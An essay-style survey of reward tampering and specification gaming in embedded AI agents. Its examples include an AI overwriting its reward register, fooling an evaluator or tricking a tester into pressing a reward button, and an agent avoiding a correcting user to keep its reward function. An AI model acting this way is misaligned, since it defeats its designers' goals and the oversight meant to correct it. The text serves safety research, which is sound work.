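# Whether Embedded Agents Have a Well-Defined Boundary Between the World and Its Measurement

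## What it means to change the world and to change the measurement

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn by raising a score. The score depends on sensors, records and computer memory, which are physical objects in the same world as whatever the score measures. A system that can act on that world can therefore raise its score either by bringing about what its designers wanted or by interfering with the measurement. Researchers call such a system an embedded agent, meaning that it and its measuring equipment are physical parts of the environment it acts on. They disagree about whether there is a well-defined boundary between an embedded agent changing the world and changing the measurement.

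Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagined a weather-controlling AI that earns reward for raising air pressure. Suppose barometers around the world supply the readings. The AI could then intervene at any link in the causal chain from the atmosphere to its reward. The chain runs from the atmosphere to the air at each barometer, the barometer's reading, a log of readings, a reward register (the piece of memory that holds the current score), and the learner, which is the program that adjusts the AI's behaviour in response to the score.

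| Link | One intervention |
|---|---|
| Atmosphere | Fill the sky with carbon dioxide, so that more gas presses down |
| Air at the instrument | Build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air |
| Reading | Set the barometers to record high pressure |
| Log | Threaten the people who enter the readings |
| Reward register | Overwrite the stored number |
| Learner | Rewrite the learning program so that it treats every number as a high one |

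Every row except the last follows Armstrong's list, with small changes. He counts the domes, the doctored barometers, the threats and the overwritten register as clear cases of "wireheading", an older term that comes from the direct electrical stimulation of a brain's pleasure centre. He is less sure about the carbon dioxide. It is a failure, since nobody wanted that atmosphere, but the pressure really has gone up everywhere.

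The target is the state of affairs that the designers want, and the measurement channel is the chain of physical events that carries information about the target to whatever computes the reward. In the table, the channel seems to begin somewhere near the second row, but that row is hard to classify. A barometer under a dome correctly measures the pressure of the air around it. That air is part of the atmosphere the designers care about, but it is also the only part the instrument touches, so it belongs to both the target and the channel.

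### The textbook convention

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The standard account is the one that Sutton and Barto (2018) give in *Reinforcement Learning*, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything else. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and chooses an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent's job is to find a policy π with a high expected return:

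$$v^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

Here E stands for the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum contains only rewards, so the atmosphere matters to the weather AI only through its effect on the number in the register.

The boundary between agent and environment is rarely the physical boundary of a robot's or animal's body. Sutton and Barto count a robot's motors and sensing hardware as part of the environment, along with an animal's muscles and sense organs. Their general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it. They always treat the computation of reward as external, even though it presumably happens inside the robot's body, because reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may know exactly how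 its reward is computed and still fail at the task, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

That "must" is a condition on the model, and the hardware may not satisfy it. In a simulated game the condition usually holds, because no sequence of moves reaches the memory that stores the score. But if the weather AI has write access to its register, the textbook's two rules conflict. The register is inside the agent by one rule, because the agent can change it arbitrarily, and outside by the other, because the reward comes from it. The formalism has no rule for choosing between them, since it was designed for tasks in which the conflict does not come up.

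### What embedding changes

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the source of the conflict with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can therefore treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. Her decision is a fact about that environment, she is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it, and she is too small to hold an accurate model of the whole.

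Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which exchanges actions, observations and rewards with its environment through fixed channels. Emmy lacks well-defined input and output channels, which is the first difference they list. One reason they give is that a large enough environment might contain copies of her, making it unclear which outputs are hers. They also imagine that AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever it does something they like. AIXI would then use its intelligence to seize the button, because controlling it yields more reward than working out what the programmers want.

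*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made the engineering version of this point earlier, under the name "environmental embedding". Researchers say that reward comes from the environment but seldom take the phrase literally. Yet even a board game's score has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could tamper with it. The paper concludes that nobody can implement an abstract objective with perfect fidelity, because some sequences of actions physically replace the objective function.

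The conclusion is too strong for many systems, because it depends on how far the agent's actions reach. If no available action affects the sensor or the transistors, the troublesome sequences do not exist, however clever the agent is. For agents that act in the open world, the conclusion is hard to avoid. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) extends it to people. A task specification may be a reward function on a computer or preferences in somebody's head, and a deployed agent could in principle alter either.

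### Tampering and gaming

Agents often cheat without tampering with the measuring hardware. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was learning to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Instead of picking the block up, the arm flipped it over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward. The height was measured correctly, but the designers had chosen the wrong quantity to measure. The arm was gaming the reward, which means raising the score by exploiting a badly chosen proxy (the measured quantity that stands in for the target) while the measurement channel works as built.

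Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player execute arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out that a capable agent could use the bug to maximize its score directly. That would be tampering, because the agent would raise its score by altering the measurement channel so that it no longer tracks the target. The simulated game would also have failed to protect its own score. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the reward process itself and exclude gaming. A commenter under Armstrong's post makes the same distinction, saying that a gaming agent exploits a misspecification in the process that computes the reward, while a tampering agent modifies the process.

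On this division, overwriting the weather AI's register is tampering. Filling the sky with carbon dioxide is gaming, because every barometer still reads correctly. The designers wanted weather that people would enjoy, but they chose a target that an unbreathable atmosphere also meets.

The distinction between tampering and gaming is harder to apply to a robot that Amodei and colleagues describe, which earns reward for seeing no mess in an office and closes its eyes. They treat this as a problem of rewarding goals that the agent can only partly observe, which they list separately from environmental embedding. Closing the eyes is tampering if the eyelids count as part of the measurement channel, because shutting them cuts the camera off from the office. It could also be called gaming, on the grounds that the camera, the eyelids and the counter all worked as built and the fault lies with whoever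 chose "messes seen" as the proxy. A robot hand in Krakovna and colleagues' collection raises the same question. It learned to hover between the camera and the object so that a human evaluator would think it had grasped the object. We can apply the definitions to such cases only after specifying what the channel includes and what "as built" covers.

### Goodhart's law

Tampering and gaming both belong to a larger family of failures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people lean on it for purposes of control. In AI safety, Goodhart's law has come to mean that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once something optimizes the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four forms:

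- Regressional: choosing the cases with the highest proxy values also selects for the noise that separates proxy from target.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into conditions where its old relation to the target no longer holds.
- Causal: acting on the proxy, or on something that connects it to the target, breaks the relation between them.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals makes the proxy worse.

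Tampering at first looks like the causal form of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant list "metric manipulation" under that form, such as a teacher changing the grades, along with "intermediary intervention", in which someone fixes a variable on the path from goal to metric and so makes the two independent. The doctored barometers and the overwritten register fit this form well enough. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, also treat tampering as causal and assign gaming to the extremal form. They draw tampering as target → proxy ← W, where W is another cause of the proxy that the agent can influence.

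Demski and Garrabrant are less sure, although Garrabrant also helped write the fourfold scheme. They observe that anything designers mark as the true repository of value gets hacked. This could be a causal effect, or equally an extremal one, since typical actions involve no manipulation but those with extremely high scores tend to be manipulative outliers. They leave open whether such hacking is one of the four forms, a fifth, or something separate.

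The adversarial label also applies. In Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases, the party that sets the metric is the one that intervenes. They classify a case as adversarial when that party gives another agent an incentive and the agent manipulates the metric. The designers of the weather AI gave it such an incentive, so three of the four labels apply to a single overwritten register. This overlap is consistent with the scheme, because the labels sort the ways in which a correlation can fail, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that these often occur together. But applying the scheme requires already knowing which variable is the goal and which is the metric, so it doesn't help someone decide whether the air under a dome belongs to one or the other.

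An engineer who confuses tampering with other Goodhart effects may apply the wrong fix. Another commenter under Armstrong's post asks why anyone should separate them, on the ground that the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. But for badly chosen proxies, Krakovna and Kumar list methods that take the proxy less literally, such as quantilization, which picks at random from a top fraction of actions instead of taking the best one. For tampering, they instead list changes to the causal structure that remove the incentive to tamper.

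### Three senses of "well defined"

A boundary is sharp if every case falls clearly on one side or the other. It is independent of the describer if people with different purposes or choices of variables would all put it in the same place. It is recoverable if an agent could work out where it lies from the data it receives. A boundary may have one of these properties without the others.

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives a case in which the boundary is sharp but depends on how one describes the system. A program learns to play a video game from the screen, and a preliminary step shrinks each image before the learner uses it. One engineer may count the shrinking as part of the environment, another as part of the agent. The optimal value function, which gives the best achievable return for each state and action, generally differs between the two descriptions,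 although the software is the same.

In Jiang's smallest example, a learning algorithm cannot distinguish two descriptions of the same problem. In one description, there are two equally likely situations and only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The learner has a single prediction available, 0.5 for both. In the other description, there is only one situation, the reward is a coin flip between 1 and 0, and the prediction is again 0.5. The action earns 0.5 on average under either description, but a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5 under the one-situation description and only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 under the two-situation description.

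Jiang's boundary is between agent and environment, so the result applies to the boundary between target and measurement only by analogy. It also depends on the learner treating the two situations alike, and a learner with a richer set of predictions could tell them apart. Still, the result shows that a boundary can be exactly defined yet make no difference to the information a given learner can use.

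The weather AI example also illustrates the other combinations. The atmosphere's upper edge is blurred because the air thins out gradually with height, but the thinning does not depend on who describes it. Whether a barometer has stuck at a high reading is a sharp question, and the answer does not depend on anyone's purposes, but a learner that receives only the number in the register may get the same data either way. Finally, the designers might define tampering as any write to the register by a program other than the logging program. This rule depends on the describer, since another team might have drawn the line elsewhere, but an agent that can read the register's write history could still apply it without error.

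### Four views of the boundary

One view is that a causal model fixes the boundary. Designers draw a diagram of what influences what and state the conditions under which they expect the reward to match the task. Tampering, roughly as Everitt and colleagues define it, is then influence on the reward process that makes one of those conditions fail. Armstrong defends the view that the boundary depends on purpose and on the choice of frame, so the same domes gradually change from tampering into something else as they grow and merge around the planet. Others look for the boundary in concepts of the world. Demski and Garrabrant discuss Daniel Dewey's observation-utility maximizer, which judges the expected outcome of each plan by its present standard of value, so a plan to hack that standard has no appeal. A fourth view is that an unusual mechanism is the mark of tampering. High readings have normally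 come from one kind of process, so a high reading that comes from a different kind is suspect.

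## The view that a causal model fixes the boundary

Two engineers may disagree about the dome over the barometer because neither has written down what the barometer is for or what conditions it needs to work. On the causal-model view, writing this down ends the disagreement. Once the engineers have drawn their diagram and stated the intended conditions, under which they expect the reward to match the target, anyone who uses the same model must reach the same verdict on an act. Before building an agent, the engineers can also often work out whether it would have a reason to tamper.

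### Causal influence diagrams

The usual notation for such a model is the causal influence diagram, a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantity it maximizes, and round nodes for everything else. An arrow into a round node or a diamond means causal influence, while an arrow into a square means the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. Each round node and diamond has a probability distribution that depends on the nodes with arrows into it, and the agent's policy supplies the distributions for the squares.

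For the weather AI, the simplest diagram is action → atmosphere → reading → reward. If the AI can also reach the barometer, the diagram needs another arrow directly from the action to the reading.

Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to find instrumental goals, which are things an agent would want only as a means to reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. If no path of arrows runs from any of its decisions, through a variable, to a reward, the agent has no instrumental reason to influence that variable, however capable it is. A path doesn't prove that the agent has such a reason, because an arrow shows only that one variable may influence another, and the actual influence may be zero.

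### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues' running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks there. In one version the reward function is itself part of the grid. Two of the tiles store numbers, and the reward at time t is

$$R_t = \Theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in goal area})$$

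Two tiles each store a number, and these numbers are the implemented reward parameters. The intended parameters, which the agent cannot change, are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The implemented function starts out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. When the agent stands on one of the two tiles, the number there flips between −1 and +1. When the agent visits a user on another tile, the user resets both numbers to their intended values.

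The intended conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the tiles that store the numbers. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing one of these conditions to fail. Formally, the conditions are a set of state-action pairs, so a program could check every move against the set. An optimal standard learner fails this check because it sets both numbers to +1. It then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it observes a reward of 2, while the intended reward is 0.

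This definition of tampering is broader than the everyday meaning. An agent that avoids the user and gathers rocks is tampering even if it does not alter its reward function, because the designers were relying on a visit to the user to correct the reward.

Everitt and colleagues treat the reward function's input separately. An observation parameter, Θ^O, describes how the task-relevant features of the state, such as the positions of the diamonds, relate to what the reward function receives. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special tile. The best policy is to fill the whole view with fake diamonds and then go to the goal area. Some variation in Θ^O is harmless, such as the change when a robot turns its head.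 Tampering with the input means pushing the relationship between the features and the input outside its intended range.

The designers have to say which features are "task-relevant" before they can classify a case in which a robot holds a photograph in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the full state of the world has not changed, but its relationship to the diamonds has. Everitt and colleagues also describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which a false input makes the reward function return the wrong reward, so on their account tampering and gaming overlap. The office robot that closes its eyes is an example of both, provided that its designers' intended range excludes closed eyes.

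They acknowledge that much depends on interpretation. They write that tampering with the reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP" (Markov decision process), the textbook formalism of states, actions and rewards. Without the labels, the grid just has some floor tiles that change the rewards for later moves, and an agent that steps on them is playing well.

With the labels, the designers can prove things. Suppose that at time k the agent judges all future states by its present reward parameters instead of those that will be in force later:

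$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Suppose also that the agent plans as if it would keep choosing its actions by those parameters. Then no path leads from the future parameters to its objective, so it has no instrumental goal to influence them. In the grid, this agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. If a variant foresees that it will later choose by different parameters, it avoids the user to preserve its present reward function, and it gathers rocks. The proof for the first agent relies on assumptions that appear in the diagram as missing arrows. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the reward function, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

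### Corrupted feedback

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, formalize the same problem as a Corrupt Feedback MDP. The model extends an earlier one for corrupted rewards, which comes with its own theorem about what such rewards can teach. It keeps three functions apart. The true reward r describes the intended task and serves only to evaluate the agent, which never sees it. The feedback function δ gives the response that the agent's supervisor supplies. The corruption function c turns that response into what the agent actually receives:

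$$D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t), \qquad \tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

S is the state, K is a query the agent submits, which may be about a hypothetical action, D is the true feedback, and D̃ is the feedback that arrives. If the supervisor sends the weather AI a 5 and the AI's register holds a 9, the corruption is 4.

This notation separates two assumptions that people usually make together. Feedback is secure if D̃ always equals D, and accurate if D represents what the designers want. Tampering requires insecure feedback, and gaming comes from inaccurate feedback. Kumar and colleagues assume accuracy throughout to study tampering alone.

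The formulas define the boundary exactly, but the modeller still has to decide what goes into δ and what goes into c. In the formal model, δ takes the true state as its input. A supervisor who relies on a doctored barometer doesn't observe the true state, so the modeller has to put the barometer's error into c. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a single realistic corruption function is difficult, because the model's states have no internal structure to show where the feedback mechanism is.

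### What agents did in REALab

REALab, the platform that gives the paper its title, avoids that choice by building the feedback mechanism out of movable objects. It is a simulated three-dimensional world with no separate reward channel. A pair of blocks, the base and the offset, stores each number as the distance between them along one axis. To write a new value, the supervisor's program moves the offset block to a position calculated from the base block's original position. If the agent moves the offset block, the next write corrects the error. But if the agent drags the base block five units back, every later reading is five too high.

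In the task that Kumar and colleagues describe, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple, behind a door that the agent can unlock by standing on a sensor, is worth 10 and ends the episode. They summarize how three agents behaved:

- The reward agent received its change in score through the blocks. It went straight to the blocks and carried them to new places, ignoring the apples.
- The imitation agent received the action that a competent demonstrator would take and learned to copy it. It gathered apples and left the blocks alone, with somewhat lower returns than the demonstrator. In theory it could have jammed the blocks so that the demonstrator became easier to copy, but it did not.
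- The value-advice agent received a rating of each action from a competent adviser and learned to maximize the rating at each step. It mostly gathered apples, but when an apple brought it right next to a block, it picked the block up and carried it around.

These are qualitative observations from one simple task, and they fit what theory predicts for each design. They don't show how often agents would tamper in other settings. In several experiments the researchers had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because agents that started too far from the blocks never discovered that moving them increased their reward.

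REALab measures corruption exactly, as the difference between the value written to a register and the value read from it afterwards. It is harder to determine whether the agent tampered. Kumar and colleagues write that they "do not have a principled way to distinguish between an agent 'actively' tampering" and one that fails to preserve the conditions its feedback mechanism needs. For example, an agent may knock a block over while exploring at random, or the blocks may drift unless held in place. They recommend comparing both the agent's corruption and its true performance with those of a baseline agent.

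The concession weakens the causal-model view only to a limited extent. Neglect poses no such difficulty in Everitt and colleagues' grid, because its designers specified that the agent must not bypass the user. REALab's designers could likewise specify who is responsible for keeping the blocks in place. But "actively" also refers to why the agent did something, and a list of conditions doesn't include the agent's reasons.

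*Discovering Agents*, a later paper by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), supplies part of what is missing. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. The simplest example is a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, ends up on the chosen side with probability 0.75, and finds cheese on the right with probability 0.9. If experimenters move the cheese mostly to the left and let the mouse learn this, it chooses differently. The same kind of experiment can distinguish influence that an agent is trying to exert from incidental influence.

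Researchers could apply this test to REALab by changing the physics so that moving a block no longer alters the reading, then retraining the agent. An agent that had carried blocks to change the reading would stop, while one that had merely bumped into them would keep doing so. Retraining is necessary because a trained policy is usually frozen and can't adapt to the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as part of the agent.

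### One act under three models

A numerical version of the dome example shows how much the boundary depends on the choice of causal model. Let P be the average pressure of the atmosphere away from the weather stations, L the pressure of the air at the barometer, and M the barometer's reading. All three start at 1,000 hectopascals. The AI seals a dome around the barometer and pumps in air until L reaches 1,030. The barometer works perfectly, so M is also 1,030, while P stays at 1,000.

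| Variables | Target | Intended condition | After the pumping | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and M | P | M stays within 2 of P | M − P = 30, so the condition fails | Tampering |
| P, L and M | P | M stays within 2 of L | M − L = 0, so the condition holds, but P has not risen | Gaming |
| P, L and M | L, "pressure at the stations" | M stays within 2 of L | M − L = 0, and the target has risen by 30 | Task done |

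The physical events are the same in every row, and none of the models contains a false statement about them. A team that models only P and M cannot distinguish the dome from a doctored barometer, because in both cases M jumps to 1,030 while P stays the same. A team that includes L can treat the barometer as the measurement channel and blame the designers for using local air as a proxy for the atmosphere. It could also require L to stay within 2 of P, which would make the dome count as tampering again. Adding L therefore does not settle whether the dome is tampering, but it gives the team a choice that cannot be expressed in the two-variable model. The last row would suit the operator of a pressurized test chamber, who wants the pressure that the pump produces.

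### The problem of variable choice

Each model gives an exact answer, so a defender of the view needs a reason to prefer one. Experiments can't provide the whole reason. Kenton and colleagues describe a procedure that discovers a causal diagram by intervening on a system and observing which parts adapt. They prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under stated assumptions. But it has to start from a given set of variables, a choice they call "a frame in which to model the system".

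Kenton and colleagues illustrate the point with a thermometer. One modeller includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings. The procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and correctness as the goal. Another modeller leaves out the blueprint, so the thermometer becomes the decision. A third leaves out correctness, so the blueprint is still the decision but the goal is to produce a particular thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider all three models reasonable. A modeller can therefore move the label "goal" from the correctness of the readings to the instrument by dropping one variable, so a boundary between target and instrument that rests on such labels can move too.

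A more detailed causal diagram can be easier to get wrong. Some learning systems combine a critic, which predicts rewards, with an actor, which picks the action the critic rates highest. A seemingly reasonable diagram of such a system treats only the critic as an agent. This implies that the system isn't trying to influence its environment or its reward, which Kenton and colleagues say is wrong. A correct detailed diagram contains two agents, but a coarser diagram with fewer variables and a single agent also gets the incentive right.

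Research on causal abstraction offers a more formal standard, since it studies when a coarse model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) starts from a test that compares two procedures. A modeller can intervene in the detailed model and then summarize the result, or translate the intervention into the coarse model and perform it there. If the summary is faithful, both procedures give the same result.

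Suppose the detailed model contains P, L and M, the coarse one contains only P and M, and the allowed interventions set one variable at a time. Pumping sets L to 1,030 in the detailed model, and the summarized result is P = 1,000 and M = 1,030. The modeller can translate pumping into the coarse model as "set M to 1,030", which gives the same result. The coarse model passes, but only because the modeller has translated the pump and the doctored barometer in the same way. Beckers and Halpern object that choosing the translation of interventions separately can hide essential differences between the interventions. Their stricter definition requires the translation of interventions to follow from the translation of states. The coarse model has no L, so setting L translates into doing nothing. The model then predicts M = 1,000 rather than 1,030, and fails.

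This yields the useful rule that a model should be fine enough to represent whatever the agent can set. For an AI with a pump, the rule eliminates the top row of the table. It does not help choose between the other two rows, which have the same variables and causal relations and differ only in what the designers want. It also does not determine which interventions belong on the list. Beckers and Halpern describe these as "the interventions that we care about for some reason or other", and say that what counts as an inessential difference is partly in the eye of the beholder.

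A model can also go wrong by treating two quantities as one variable. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines consider a hypothetical study of total cholesterol, which is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. "Set total cholesterol to medium" could mean high LDL with low HDL, which gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease, or low LDL with high HDL, which gives 0.1. Their figures imply a rate of about 0.48 in the untreated population, so the same instruction could either harm or help. The most informative honest answer about its effect is the whole range, though "can't tell" is also acceptable. A randomized trial would produce a single number, and nothing in the result would show that it depended on how the experimenters had changed the cholesterol.

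The confusion has a real precedent in research on cholesterol. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) notes that some diet trials found that higher total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease, while others found the opposite. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that, for some ways of interpreting and carrying out the interventions, perhaps no causal graph linking total cholesterol and heart disease is adequate.

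Spirtes and Scheines add that an ambiguous manipulation can have a definite effect on one variable and an indefinite effect on another. This happens when a designer uses the single variable "air pressure" for both P and L. Raising "air pressure" to 1,030 makes the barometer read 1,030 whether the AI has changed the atmosphere or filled a dome, but the effect on the weather depends on which it did. Since the reward depends only on the reading, it is the same in both cases, even though the difference matters to the designer.

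One way to handle such ambiguity is to assign probabilities to the different ways of carrying out an intervention. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) takes this approach to "setting the temperature" of a gas. Many arrangements of molecular speeds have the same average, but some are far more likely than others, and accelerating a single molecule to an extreme speed may be impossible. The approach works well for air conditioners but is less reassuring for an optimizing agent, which will choose the easiest method available, even if that method was very unlikely before the agent arrived.

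### Whether a stated model is enough

An engineer can reply that none of this matters in practice. The designers of a particular system know what they want from it, and they need a criterion that their own team can apply, even if other people would have chosen different variables. Their model must be explicit so that colleagues can inspect it and object, but it need not be the only correct one. Everitt and colleagues defend their assumptions similarly, arguing that real systems may not fully satisfy them, but designers who know what they are can judge case by case how far they hold. Kumar and colleagues likewise conclude that the tampering problem is well-posed, because people can study it formally and experimentally.

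Kenton and colleagues' advice on choosing variables supports the reply. Variables should represent things the modeller cares about, and it should be clear how to measure and intervene on each one. They should also be logically independent, meaning that no value of one excludes a value of another. The dome model would fail this last requirement if P were the average over all the air, including the air at the instrument, because an enormous value of L would then exclude a low value of P. The weather team would have to redefine its variables, for example by leaving the air at the stations out of P, as the numerical example did. To do this, the team would have to decide, preferably before the AI finds the pump, whether that air is part of what it wants.

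The reply shows that the boundary can be sharp, but it leaves the boundary dependent on who describes the system. It also does not show that anyone can apply the criterion outside a simulator. REALab's experimenters can compare what the supervisor wrote with what the agent read because they run the simulator. The weather team can check that M is within 2 of P only if it has another way of measuring P, and the AI may be able to influence that measurement too.

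A written model may also leave out something that changes the answer. Kenton and colleagues re-examine a published diagram of a recommender system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its user. In the diagram, no path to the predicted clicks runs through the user's later opinions, and researchers had concluded in an earlier analysis that the system had no incentive to shift those opinions. But if engineers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations changes the predictions, and the system adapts to it. The diagram is the same whether or not this dependence exists. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis from such diagrams is trustworthy only when the rules governing the non-decision variables do not depend on one another. A team that relies on a stated model therefore also has to state that these rules are independent.

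The larger risk is that the designers will not think of the relevant condition. Commenting on the online post in which Kumar, Uesato and colleagues announced their work, one reader was "somewhat nervous about reliance on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is". An example in the paper gives some reason for this concern. A personal assistant enlarges the text on its user's screen, which is mostly an ordinary change to the world. If the larger text makes parts of a feedback survey harder to notice, it also changes the measurement. A condition such as "the user sees every question" would classify the act exactly, but a designer would first have to realize that enlarging the text could affect the survey.

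## The view that the boundary depends on purpose and on the choice of frame

Three causal models led to three different verdicts on the dome over the barometer, though none contained a mistake. On a second view, further work on the models would not remove the disagreement, because whether an act is tampering depends on what somebody wanted from the measurement and on how that person divided the world into agent, channel and target. These are separate claims, since engineers can agree on every variable and still want different things, or want the same thing and still draw the line around the agent in different places.

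### One act, two purposes

Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, defends the first claim with an example. A laboratory builds an AI and invites a person to help test it. The person is supposed to press a button if the AI seems to be behaving well, and the AI's reward depends entirely on the button. The AI tricks the person into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of tampering. But suppose the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the laboratory wants the button pressed so that he will go away. The same trick by the same software is then what the laboratory wanted. Armstrong concludes that wireheading is not a natural category and exists only relative to a desired goal. He suspects that similar failures in related research, such as work on limiting an AI's side effects, also can't be defined without at least a partial account of what people value.

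An auditor who had the whole program and a full record of its behaviour could not tell the two versions apart without asking the laboratory what the button was for. So the machine alone can't determine the boundary, and the AI can't infer the boundary from its rewards, which are the same in both versions.

The verdict can depend on a purpose without being a matter of opinion. A substance is an antidote only in relation to some poison, but once the poison is specified, whether the antidote works is a question of chemistry. Likewise, if the laboratory wants an honest assessment, the trick defeats that purpose whatever anyone says afterwards. A verdict of no tampering wouldn't make the act acceptable, because the AI deceives the inspector in both versions and gives him the same reason to complain.

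The relevant purpose can be hard to identify even within one person. A commenter under the post says that a heroin addict may feel he is getting what he wants, and that his behaviour looks like wireheading only to someone who rejects his values. Armstrong mostly agrees, but replies that addicts sometimes prefer not to have heroin, and that he himself has read the news when he did not want to before, during or after reading it. His reply implies that an addict's behaviour can count as wireheading by the addict's own purposes. But anyone applying the test must still specify whose purposes count, and when.

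### Narrow channels

In his later post with the weather AI, Armstrong turned this into a definition. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure that goal, and the channel then fails to measure it. Everitt and colleagues require someone to mark the channel on a diagram beforehand, but Armstrong requires only that someone can usefully describe part of the set-up as a narrow channel after seeing what the agent did. This helps address the worry that designers will overlook a way of interfering, but each case requires more judgement.

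He does not count the carbon dioxide case as wireheading because the AI has not taken over a "narrow" part of the world that stands in for the rest. It fills the sky with gas, which is action on the same scale as its goal. Teaching to the test is also not wireheading in typical schools, because the school optimizes test results by drilling and training students, which teachers would do to some extent anyway.

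Armstrong's hardest example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a learning program circled endlessly, hitting the same targets to raise its score, instead of finishing the race. He thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because the game contains little besides steering a boat and hitting targets. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if a program found a similar loop in SimCity, where the score is supposed to reflect building and running a whole city, because the loop would involve much less of what the score was meant to measure.

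Narrowness is therefore a ratio between the channel and the goal, and size is an imperfect guide to it. Physicists use detectors as large as buildings to measure single particles, and a program that falsified a detector's output would be tampering even though the channel is far larger than the thing it measures. The definition still needs the word "narrow", because without it the carbon dioxide would count as wireheading, since the barometers stop tracking pleasant weather once the atmosphere is unbreathable.

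### Growing domes

Armstrong uses the growing domes to argue that any such definition must have unclear cases, since small domes are clearly wireheading and a single dome around the planet is clearly not.

The numbers show how long the unclear stretch is. Suppose there are 10,000 weather stations, each under a circular dome, and the AI manufactures enough gas to raise the pressure inside from 1,000 to 1,030 hectopascals while the pressure outside stays the same. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres. Ignoring overlap, the domes have the following effects:

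| Radius of each dome | Share of surface covered | Average surface pressure | Reading minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.006% | 1,000.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 km | 0.6% | 1,000.2 | 29.8 |
| 50 km | 15% | 1,004.6 | 25.4 |
| 90 km | 50% | 1,015.0 | 15.0 |
| 127 km | 100% | 1,030.0 | 0.0 |

Every barometer reads 1,030 in every row. As a report on the planet, the reading is almost entirely false at a radius of 1 kilometre and true at 127 kilometres, with no natural cutoff in between. A team could say that tampering ends when the reading is within 2 hectopascals of the average, at a radius of about 123 kilometres. If it tolerated a gap of 5 hectopascals, it would put the end at about 116 kilometres. Both cutoffs are precise, but the team has to choose the tolerance based on what it needs the reading for.

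The team's purpose also determines which average matters. If the goal is weather that people enjoy, and most of the stations are near towns, 50-kilometre domes might enclose most of the population while covering only 15% of the surface. The AI would then be close to success if the average is weighted by population, but far from it if the average is weighted by area.

A commenter objects that the smooth series of domes does not correspond to a smooth series of agents. A small change in what an agent wants can produce a large change in its best plan. The commenter thinks that no reasonably simple goal between one that favours small domes and one that favours a single large dome would favour medium-sized domes.

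A simple model supports this. Let c be the share of the surface that the domes cover, and suppose that the AI gives weight w to the rise in the readings and weight 1 − w to the rise in the true average. Let the cost of building be 10c. The AI's score is

$$U(c) = 30w + 30(1-w)c - 10c$$

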